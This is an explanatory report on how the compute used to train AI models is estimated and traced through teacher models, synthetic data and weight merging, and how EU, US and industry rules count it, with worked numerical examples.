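# Verifiable Accounting of the Compute Embodied in AI Models

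## What training compute is and how it is measured

Compute accounting means recording how much computation goes into an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount.

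Several researchers have proposed recording the embodied compute of every significant model. This is the computation used in the model's own training plus the computation it inherited from earlier models, with each operation counted once. Chips would help to prove the figures, so that a regulator or a foreign government need not rely on the developer's claims. No complete record of this kind exists, but there are proposals, some early hardware designs, and laws that cover part of the idea. All of them start from a simpler quantity, training compute, which is the number of FLOP used to train a model.

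### From chips to a trained model

The models in this report are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters is stored as a file of 3.8 billion numbers.

The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

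Training usually begins with random weights. The network processes an example and produces an output (the forward pass). The training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, works back through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into words or word fragments called tokens, and the task is to predict the next token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This long first stage, on a large and varied body of text or images, is called pre-training.

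Later stages adapt the result. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the weights towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. Running a model to get outputs, without changing its weights, is called inference. Chatbots use inference to answer questions, but reinforcement learning also uses it to generate the attempts, so training a model and running it are not entirely separate.

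Computation used on one model can also benefit another through synthetic data, distillation or weight merging. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has produced, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Distillation means training one model, often a small one, to imitate the outputs of another, called its teacher. Weight merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them. Merging takes almost no computation, but the merged model benefits from all the computation used on the originals, so a figure that counts only the merging step would omit nearly all of it.

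### Two ways to estimate the total

FLOP measures the amount of computation used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike.

Developers rarely count operations one by one. They estimate, working either from the design of the model or from the machines that ran the training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act, give a formula for each method. For a typical language model the design-based formula is:

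C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4, because it involves both carrying the error back through the network and calculating the adjustment for each weight.

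The Commission's first worked example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model on the Commission's list has 600 million parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1.7 times the compute of the previous model, even though this one is less than a sixth of the size. D includes repeated tokens, so it is about 10 trillion for a model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times.

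The formula fits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. In many large models, each token passes through only part of the network, so P must count only the parameters used for each token. Otherwise the estimate is far too high. The formula also omits the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once. The European Commission tries to exclude the cases where this matters by limiting the formula to models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, but as written, practically every modern language model passes that test. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares the context length with the network's *width*, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. By that comparison, a network of width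 4,096 with a context of 4,096 tokens does about 8% more work than the formula counts. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the omitted work is more than two and a half times the counted work.

The hardware-based formula avoids the model's design altogether:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

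The Commission's example is an image-generating model whose published description gives 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the figure supplies N × L in a single number, and it makes no difference whether 1,000 chips ran for 200 hours or 100 chips for 2,000. Converting to seconds gives 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

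C ≈ (7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

U is the least certain of these numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and published speeds are theoretical maximums, as *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out. The 50% in the example is an assumption. At 30%, the same GPU-hours would give about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the 10^23 that the Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

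The two formulas draw on different evidence, so each provides a rough check on the other. At the speed and utilisation in the image-model example, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model would need about 140,000 GPU-hours. A developer who reported a tenth of that on the same chips would need to explain the difference. The two results will never match exactly. For instance, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The chips perform those extra operations, but the design-based formula leaves them out, and the European Commission does not require developers to include them.

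Measured compute also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips can work with numbers of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and they run faster at lower precision. The Commission counts every operation equally. *Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 proposal for limits on large training runs, suggests weighting operations by number format instead. A 16-bit multiplication would count as 1.2 "standard FLOP", an 8-bit one as 1.0 and one in a common 4-bit format as 0.7, though the proposal leaves the exact weights open to negotiation. With these weights, 10^25 multiplications would count as 1.2 × 10^25 standard FLOP at 16 bits and 0.7 × 10^25 in the 4-bit format.

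The Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and documents the assumptions behind it. This margin is loose by the standards of financial accounting, but it is precise enough to compare models whose training compute differs by factors of ten.

### Why regulators are drawn to compute

AI chips are physical objects in short supply. Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML could supply, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. They calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Users must own or rent such chips, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. By contrast, anyone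 can copy published data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost.

Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single figure that developers can estimate without much trouble. The European Commission chose it partly for this reason, while conceding that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A developer who has fixed P and D, or has booked a cluster for three months, can work out C before training finishes, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. EU law makes use of these early estimates. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for the strictest duties, or of learning that it will reach it.

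Counting chips is much easier than establishing what they did. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but Sastry and colleagues note that they do not show which models it hosts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had set up an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Ambiguous definitions are a further problem because they create loopholes that can undermine the rules, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

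### Chip registers, model registers and compute graphs

Proposals for better records use similar words for different things. Suppose a company rents 4,000 chips, downloads another firm's free model, fine-tunes it on text generated by a third firm's model, and sells the result.

A chip register would show who owns the 4,000 chips and where they are, but even a perfect one would contain nothing about the company's new model. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the report by Sastry and colleagues, describes a version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to an international registry. Auditors would check the registry regularly, and each chip might carry a unique identifier. The summary also mentions the risk of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

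A model register would list that model with its developer and facts such as its training compute. The EU has the beginnings of one, but it is not public and covers only the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that developers of these models must notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, through a confidential document platform.

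The free model and the generated text would appear in a compute graph, a record of which computations fed into which others. The embodied compute is the total computation found by tracing the graph back from the new model, through the other firms' training runs, and counting each computation once. The company's own fine-tuning might be a tiny part of that total.

The full proposal combines all of these records because each is weak alone. Developers can omit a training run from the declarations used to build a compute graph. A chip register makes the omission harder to hide, because inspectors can see how much hardware a company holds and estimate roughly how much computation it should be able to account for. A model register links the total to a particular model and to someone responsible for it. These parts can still be developed separately. *Compute Thresholds* specifies how to add up a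 compute graph and leaves registration, hardware tracking and verification for later.

The parts of compute accounting were also proposed separately. In October 2022 a blog post on "stock and flow accounting" proposed that holders of regulated chips declare in real time who has which numbered chip, with penalties for undeclared transfers. Cullen (2022), in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, looked for precedents in how governments track nuclear material, firearms and cars. Around the same time CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for compute accounting standards. It argued that companies do not invent their own financial accounting methods, yet compute had no generally accepted standard, sometimes not even between divisions of one large company, and many of the available tools estimated usage instead of measuring it. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST in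 the United States and the international organisations ISO and IEEE to develop a standard with the companies that already tracked their own use. These proposals did not cover inheritance between models. *Compute Thresholds* did so in 2023 by counting everything in a training run's causal history, and the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human later set out a "compute causal graph" for a model's outputs. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues published designs for a trusted processor that would sit beside an AI chip and count its operations, a technology that Ansari still classes as needing research and development.

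## Tracing a model's compute back through its ancestors

The formulas for training compute cover a single training run, but a model can depend more on earlier models than on its own run. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excludes the compute used to train R1.

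Such borrowing is now routine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common loop in which a strong model, or a group of AI agents, turns a small amount of real data into a large pool of synthetic data. In some versions of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. An ancestor is any earlier model whose weights or outputs, including scores, were used to build a later one. Anyone measuring a model's embodied compute has to trace these ancestors and decide how far back to go.

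### Two definitions

In *Compute Thresholds*, David Dalrymple ("davidad") calls embodied compute *compute graph size*. To calculate it, the developer of a planned training run lists everything that will go into the run, then everything that went into those inputs, and so on back to September 2021, and adds up all the computation, weighted by number format. Dalrymple specifically includes the base models that fine-tuning starts from and any models that *may* have generated some of the training data, so a developer who is unsure where some text came from can't leave out its possible source.

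Under a safe harbour, developers need not trace their inputs if every number the run starts from is either random or comes from data that provably existed before September 2021. Random weights carry over no compute from earlier models, and a web page saved in 2020 can't contain the output of a model from 2024. The developer must also join the old pieces of data together in random order, which destroys any message their arrangement could carry. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have assembled any new AI-written text from old data, since its individual letters existed long before 2021.

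Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took up the same idea in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He argued for a limit on the total computation that goes into any neural network, including the computation used to prepare data and to train any existing models used to make it. He referred readers to Dalrymple for the details, then published his own definition in 2025 in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*.

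Aguirre starts from an output, such as a chatbot's answer. The *compute causal graph* of that output is the set of all digital computations that could have changed it if their results had been different. It includes the inference that produced the output, the model's training, and the computation behind the input and the training data. If any of these came from another AI model, the tracing continues through that model's history. The tracing stops where "a human has provided a significant change to the input".

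Dalrymple counts what went into a model, whereas Aguirre counts whatever could have affected it. Aguirre includes any earlier computation with a physical route to the output unless there is a clear reason to believe that it had no effect, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to leave something out.

He derives three quantities from the graph:

- **Training Compute** is the total for everything in the causal graph of a neural network. With the capital letters it means embodied compute, not just the FLOP in the model's own training run. The two figures agree for a single network trained on data that humans created.
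- **Output Compute** is the total behind one particular output, including every neural network that contributed to it.
- **Inference Compute Rate** is the change in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters and a Training Compute of 10^26 FLOP writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating the answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. This is only two trillionths of the model's Training Compute, so for short answers from one model, Output Compute practically equals Training Compute. The difference matters when several models work together. If an unrelated model, also with a Training Compute of 10^26 FLOP, checks the answer before the user sees it, the Output Compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

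For a model that runs steadily, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s very roughly with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He treats the change in Output Compute as the computation used to produce the next output, which is usually correct. But if the checking model is first used for the second answer, ten seconds after the first, Output Compute jumps by 10^26 FLOP and the rate is 10^25 FLOP/s, the speed of about ten billion H100s. A usable standard would have to count only new inference in the rate.

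Output Compute is also hard to bound for AI agents that keep notes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that a system can store the results of one inference run and use them in another, and that a different agent may later retrieve them with no record of their origin. Aguirre eventually wants every output to carry a cryptographically attested compute total. A stored note would then keep its total if every system that handled it preserved the label.

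### Adding up a family of models

An invented family of models shows how the addition works. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Step | New computation | Embodied compute |
|---|---|---|
| T, a private teacher model | 200 | 200 |
| Synthetic text generated with T, most of it discarded | 10 | 210 |
| B, a base model trained partly on that text | 50 | 260 |
| F1, a fine-tuned version of B | 2 | 262 |
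| F2, another fine-tuned version of B | 3 | 263 |
| M, the average of F1's and F2's weights | almost 0 | 265 |

M embodies 200 + 10 + 50 + 2 + 3 = 265 units. Adding the totals of its two parents gives 262 + 263 = 525, which is almost twice as much, because F1 and F2 share the 260 units behind B and the sum includes them twice. If A(X) is the set of all computations behind a model X, and E(X) is their total in FLOP, then:

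A(M) = A(F1) ∪ A(F2)

E(M) = E(F1) + E(F2) − E(shared) = 262 + 263 − 260 = 265

The symbol ∪ stands for the union of two sets, which contains each member once even if it appears in both. Aguirre defines the causal graph as a set, so it also contains each member only once.

The error grows with repetition. A developer could average F1 and F2 in two slightly different proportions, average the two results in two different proportions, and so on. Each round doubles the sum of the parents' totals. After ten rounds, the sum would be 525 × 2^9, or about 270,000 units. The correct total would still be 265, because the developer would have performed almost no computation since making F2.

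Certificates therefore have to identify a model's ancestors, or point to a register that does. Suppose that F1 and F2 come from different companies, and each has a certificate that states only its total. An inspector who sees 262 and 263 can conclude only that M embodies between 263 units, if all the computations that went into F1 also went into F2, and 525, if the two share none. To get 265, the inspector needs to know which computations went into each parent. A chip that signs running totals has the same problem.

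Most of M's total also comes from outside. T is private, and training it took 200 of the 265 units. The developer of B may have bought the synthetic text without ever learning how T's owner trained it. Casper and colleagues note that customers of closed systems often don't know how much compute their queries use, and would let them estimate it from context and the market price of computing. Such an estimate may be good enough for the 10 units of text generation, but it is much less useful for the 200 units of training, because training compute is hard to infer from the price of a query.

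By Aguirre's test, the 	compute used to generate text counts even if the text is later discarded, because the filter might have accepted a rejected passage had it come out differently. A model with 500 billion parameters performs about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is the 10 units in the table. All 10 belong in the graph even if a filtering program kept only a fifth of the tokens. Counting only the kept tokens would give 2 units, and M would embody 257. That would also leave out computation that improved the quality of the training text, since B benefits when a developer generates far more text than necessary and keeps the best.

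### One teacher, a thousand students

Developers can reuse synthetic data as often as they like. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation uses, had a teacher model answer each set of prompts once, then used the answers to train student models of several sizes with several training settings.

Suppose a thousand students train on the text that T generated with 10 units of compute, and each student takes 1 unit to train. Each student embodies 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 units. These figures add up to 211,000 units, but the computers performed only 200 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,210. Embodied compute describes one model at a time, so adding the figures together does not give the total compute a company or country has used.

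Dalrymple and Aguirre both assign all of the teacher's compute to each student, which is the better choice for judging an individual model. An accountant might prefer to divide that compute among the students, as a factory spreads the cost of a machine over its products. Each student would then inherit 0.21 units, for a total of 1.21. The thousand totals would add up correctly, but each would fall whenever somebody trained another student, even though the existing students would be no less capable. A developer could also lower a model's total by training a few hundred extra students and discarding them.

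### Text from the web

Each developer in the invented family knows which models it used, but nobody knows which models produced the AI text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saved between January 2019 and August 2026. It used AI-detection programs and corrected the results for their known error rates. It estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The paper concludes that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones, since developers train new models on this text.

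The exact share is less certain than the trend. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The study used one detector and did not correct for the detector's errors, which probably explains part of the gap. Tracing a model's ancestors would be harder than estimating the share of AI text across millions of pages, because the tracer would have to establish that a particular page came from a particular model with a known amount of compute behind it.

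Under a strict causal rule, an ancestor counts in full however small its contribution, so even a little of this text has a large effect. One page written by T adds all 200 units. Suppose the models whose text is on the web embody 2,000 units in total, and two developers train on the same crawl, one using 1 unit and the other 100. Their models embody 2,001 and 2,100 units. The hundredfold difference in training compute becomes a 5% difference in embodied compute, well inside the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts for ordinary training compute.

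So a strict rule makes new models inherit the compute of nearly all earlier ones, or at least those whose output reached the web. A small model's embodied compute would depend mostly on the date of its training data. Only models whose own training compute far exceeded this shared inheritance would still stand out.

Careful selection of pages would reduce the amount of AI text but not eliminate it. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of pages on university and government sites. Some of those must be false alarms, since their detector flagged 0.57% of .edu pages in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Even if only one page in a thousand were AI-written, a crawl of a billion pages would contain a million of them. Under Aguirre's burden of proof,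 a developer could exclude a given model only with a clear reason to believe that none of those million pages came from it.

### Code, experiments and discarded trials

AI models also write the programs that train other AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That share was 25% in October 2024. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* described OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as materially helping to build their own successors.

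Changing a line of code in the training program could change the trained model, so the computation that produced the line passes Aguirre's test. Human review doesn't obviously break the chain, because a reviewer who approves code without editing it hasn't changed it. Code that a person writes may also depend on a model's computation. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The chain can also cross between companies. The Decoder cites a report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. If any of their code helps to train a Gemini model, Google needs a compute figure from Anthropic to complete its own.

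Inherited compute matters more for small models than for large ones. Suppose a laboratory trains flagship models with 100, 300 and 900 units of compute, and each writes code for the next. The third embodies 1,300 units, or 44% more than its own training used. If compute keeps tripling, earlier models in this line can never add more than 50%, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... approaches 1/2. A 44% increase is inconvenient, but it would not lead anyone to confuse a frontier model with an ordinary one. If the same laboratory then trains a small model using 1 unit and some code that the third flagship wrote, the small model embodies 1,301 units, slightly more than the flagship.

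Research can shape a model without contributing any weights or outputs to it. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 units of compute on hundreds of small training runs, and a researcher uses the results to decide to train the next model on its data in a different order. Only that decision carries over to the next model. A strict causal rule would still count the 30 units, and would count them again for any competitor who read about the finding. It would also count the experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, on how performance improves with scale, towards almost every large language model since. Dalrymple's date excludes those experiments, as does Aguirre's human cut-off if a researcher's decision is a significant human change. Casper and colleagues treat basic research as a grey area, since no company keeps its research projects completely separate, and would have developers explain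 their choices in an itemised report.

Aguirre's answer depends on a person reading the results. The Next Web describes an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum and tried again. If agents like these discovered the better data order and changed the training program themselves, the 30 units would count. Two laboratories could therefore run identical experiments and train identical models, but the one with fewer people involved would report more compute.

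For Aguirre this may be an advantage. He wrote in 2023 that humans still drove most of the improvement from one generation of AI to the next, and warned that AI systems could take over more of it with each round. A measure that grows as people withdraw from the process would track that shift. But it would be a poor guide to differences between the models themselves, because it would give different values to the two identical models.

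Discarded trials raise the same issue. If a developer trains 20 candidate versions of B at 50 units each and keeps the best, the total could be 50 or 1,000. *Keep the Future Human* explicitly excludes trials that developers discard "on the basis of human judgment." If a program compares the test scores and picks the winner, the exclusion does not apply. All 20 runs then belong in the graph, because a different result in any losing run could have made it the winner. A developer could avoid counting 950 units by having an employee look at the same scores and select the highest.

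Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, arguing that leaving them out lets developers hide a large part of the development process. However, picking the best of 20 runs improves the result only somewhat, and nobody would expect it to match a single run with 20 times the compute. Including the discarded runs gives a better record of effort, though the total without them is probably closer to what the chosen model gained.

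### Where to stop counting

Each proposal needs a way to limit how much of the industry's compute counts as part of a model's history. Dalrymple uses a cutoff date, Aguirre uses human involvement, and Casper and colleagues exempt resources that anyone can get for free.

Dalrymple's date is the easiest to apply, because archives such as Common Crawl hold dated copies of web pages. September 2021 is also a sensible choice because it came fourteen months before ChatGPT, when the web held very little AI text. But the safe harbour protects only developers who give up everything written since, and few customers want a chatbot with no knowledge of the past five years. Anyone who uses newer data must still follow the strict rule and count its enormous shared inheritance. Moving the date forward would not help much. With a date of September 2025, all the synthetic text that T had generated by then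 would become provably old data, and a developer could train on it without counting T.

The safe harbour has a gap even with the original date. A developer could use a powerful new model to select the most instructive 1% of web pages from before September 2021, then shuffle them and train on them. The run would qualify because all the data is old and its order is random, but the new model's compute would not be counted even though the model shaped the training data. The safe harbour also covers only the numbers that a run starts from, so if a recent model wrote the training program, that model's compute would not be counted either.

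Aguirre's cut-off has a better rationale. Human work is the one ingredient that FLOP cannot measure, so it makes sense to stop where a person has supplied the substance. But "significant" is vague. In the acknowledgements of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Aguirre writes that he used Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and criticism, and jokingly rates the AI involvement at about 3 out of 10 on a scale that he admits does not exist. A developer who trains a model on the essay has no way to decide whether Claude and ChatGPT count as the model's ancestors.

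Whether a chatbot stays in the graph also depends on who edits last. A person who rewrites a chatbot's draft removes the chatbot from the graph, but a chatbot that polishes a person's draft stays in it, even though the two finished pages might be indistinguishable. Visokay and colleagues count AI-generated and AI-edited text together, so their 24% includes an unknown number of pages that people mostly wrote themselves.

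Casper and colleagues would count what a developer does itself, buys, or obtains through partnerships, but not open resources that already existed. They argue that records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent, and that free resources provide a level of capability that anyone can reach without effort. Public web pages would also be exempt, so the ancestry that models share through them would not count. They suggest still counting open resources that the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, continue training it, and leave out the compute it had already used.

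In the invented family, suppose the developer of B puts its weights online for free. An unrelated company that makes F1, F2 and M from them would count 5 units. B's own developer would count 265 if it started the same work a month later, and 5 if it waited a year. M's weights could be identical in all three cases. This rule measures how much a developer has added to what was publicly available, which may be a fair basis for deciding who should have legal duties, but it doesn't measure the computation embodied in M. The rule would also let other developers distill T without counting the 200 units if a customer of T's owner posted T's answers online as a free dataset.

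A narrower rule could combine parts of all three. It would count an ancestor whenever a developer deliberately used it, whether by loading its weights, training on text known to be its output, or using it to select or score training data. These acts usually leave records that an auditor could examine, such as job logs, invoices and download records. Text that arrived unnoticed in a general web crawl would not count. M would still embody 265 units whether or not B was free, and the customer's dataset of T's answers would count for anyone who knew what it was. The distinction is causally arbitrary, because a page has the same influence on training whether or not anyone knew its source, and it would reward developers for not asking where their data came from. Whether to count coding assistants would need a separate decision. Using one is as deliberate as using a teacher model, and counting it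 would give nearly every new model at a leading laboratory, however small, the embodied compute of a flagship.

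## Which computations the rules count

No rule now in force counts all the computation that contributed to a model. Legislators, regulators and companies start with the model's own training and add some of the computation behind it, but they disagree about how much to add. This mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Developers now depend much more on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, whose compute the rules often leave out.

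### Who has written rules

The most detailed official rule, an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, defines training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, and for the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For the most advanced models, which the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and for the 10^25 FLOP test for systemic risk, the Commission uses a wider *cumulative* figure. This generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

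The consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP for the lower test, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models on its list were non-commercial research projects, and so not typical of what the Act should cover.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will follow them in enforcement, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently in error, but describes the same 10^23 test.

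The outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had advised the Commission, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, to count all computation that directly contributes to weight updates, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. They admitted that AI companies share little about their methods, and that much of their own guidance came from limited data and informal conversations with employees.

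The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a shorter set of principles in May 2024. Its *Issue Brief* counts only the compute used to train the final model. If a product combines models that were not trained together, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, the developer would report each one separately.

Casper and colleagues object that the Forum's approach would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. Their own seven principles exempt only free resources made by others and work done solely to reduce risks to society. They also recommend that regulators set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and update these and the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

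The rules use thresholds for both compute and cost because developers can reduce one by spending more of the other. Hiring people to write text uses no compute but costs more than generating it with a model, which uses a lot of compute. A developer could therefore stay under a compute threshold by hiring writers, or under a cost threshold by generating text. Neither approach avoids the rules if crossing either threshold triggers them.

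American laws give much less detail on how to count operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, so a model under either figure was exempt. New York has since amended the act. The federal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule that the US government issued in January 2025 and rescinded within months, controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

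### The rules item by item

| Item | European Commission (cumulative figure) | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts it, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Count it |
| Training of a teacher model | Leaves it out | Not mentioned | Count it, unless the teacher is a free resource |
| Merged weights | Counts the training behind them | Counts it if further training follows the merger | Count it, unless the weights are a free resource |
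| Open resources | Counts open weights, leaves out public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Leave them out, except the developer's own recent releases |
| Safety work | Leaves out testing, counts training | Not mentioned | Leave it out if it only reduces risk |
| Failed experiments | Leaves them out if only people learned from them | Leaves out discarded versions | Count discarded versions |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Count it |
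| Numerical precision | Treats all operations equally | Treats all operations equally | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% overall | Under 5% from approximations | Reasonable estimates, with reasons |

The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because testing a model doesn't improve it. But it counts safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because that changes the model's weights. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety training to avoid penalising developers for making their models safer. However, much training makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably, and a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to describe this as safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a written justification that an auditor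 could check.

Whether the Commission counts the compute used in a failed experiment depends on how the results reached the final model. It excludes compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that led to a more efficient training method. Like Aguirre's cut-off, the exemption as worded would not cover experiments that AI agents run and act on themselves.

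### One model, three totals

Model M from the invented family is the average of two fine-tuned versions of a base model, B. B's training data included text from a private teacher model, T. The computation in M's full causal history totaled 265 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's cumulative figure leaves out the 200 units used to train T. It includes the 10 units used to generate T's text, although the developer discarded most of that text, as well as the training of B and both fine-tuned versions:

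10 + 50 + 2 + 3 = 65

Counting only training passes removes the text generation as well:

50 + 2 + 3 = 55

California's definition most naturally gives 55, since it includes earlier training and later modifications but has no clause on synthetic data. The Frontier Model Forum's brief probably also gives 55, but it doesn't quite fit M, because it treats a combination of separately trained models as a single model if the developer then trains the result further, and M's developer only averaged the weights. Casper and colleagues' principles give 265 if M's developer made or paid for everything.

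A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100 units, so M passes it only if the count includes T's training. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 units, and M passes it under all three counts. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, the choice of rule would matter for M there too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for that increase in 2025, arguing that the 10^25 threshold would cover less capable models than the legislators intended.

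The Commission may still change the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold.

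### Can developers count the compute behind synthetic data?

The model that writes synthetic text is often far larger than the one that learns from it, so the writing can take much more compute than the learning. T's 10 trillion tokens took 10^25 FLOP to generate. Suppose a developer uses them all to train a student with 3.8 billion parameters:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating the text takes about 44 times as much compute as training the student. If the text is private, the student's cumulative figure is just above 10^25, so EU law presumes that this very small model poses a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but publishing the text would be an easier way to avoid it.

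The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data from anything else on the web. That reason makes sense for stray AI text in a crawl, but the exemption also covers datasets whose origin the developer knows, and the annex makes no exception for data the developer published itself. Posting the 10 trillion tokens online would cut the student model's counted compute from 1.02 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP without changing the model. Casper and colleagues' exception for a developer's own recent releases would prevent this for about six months.

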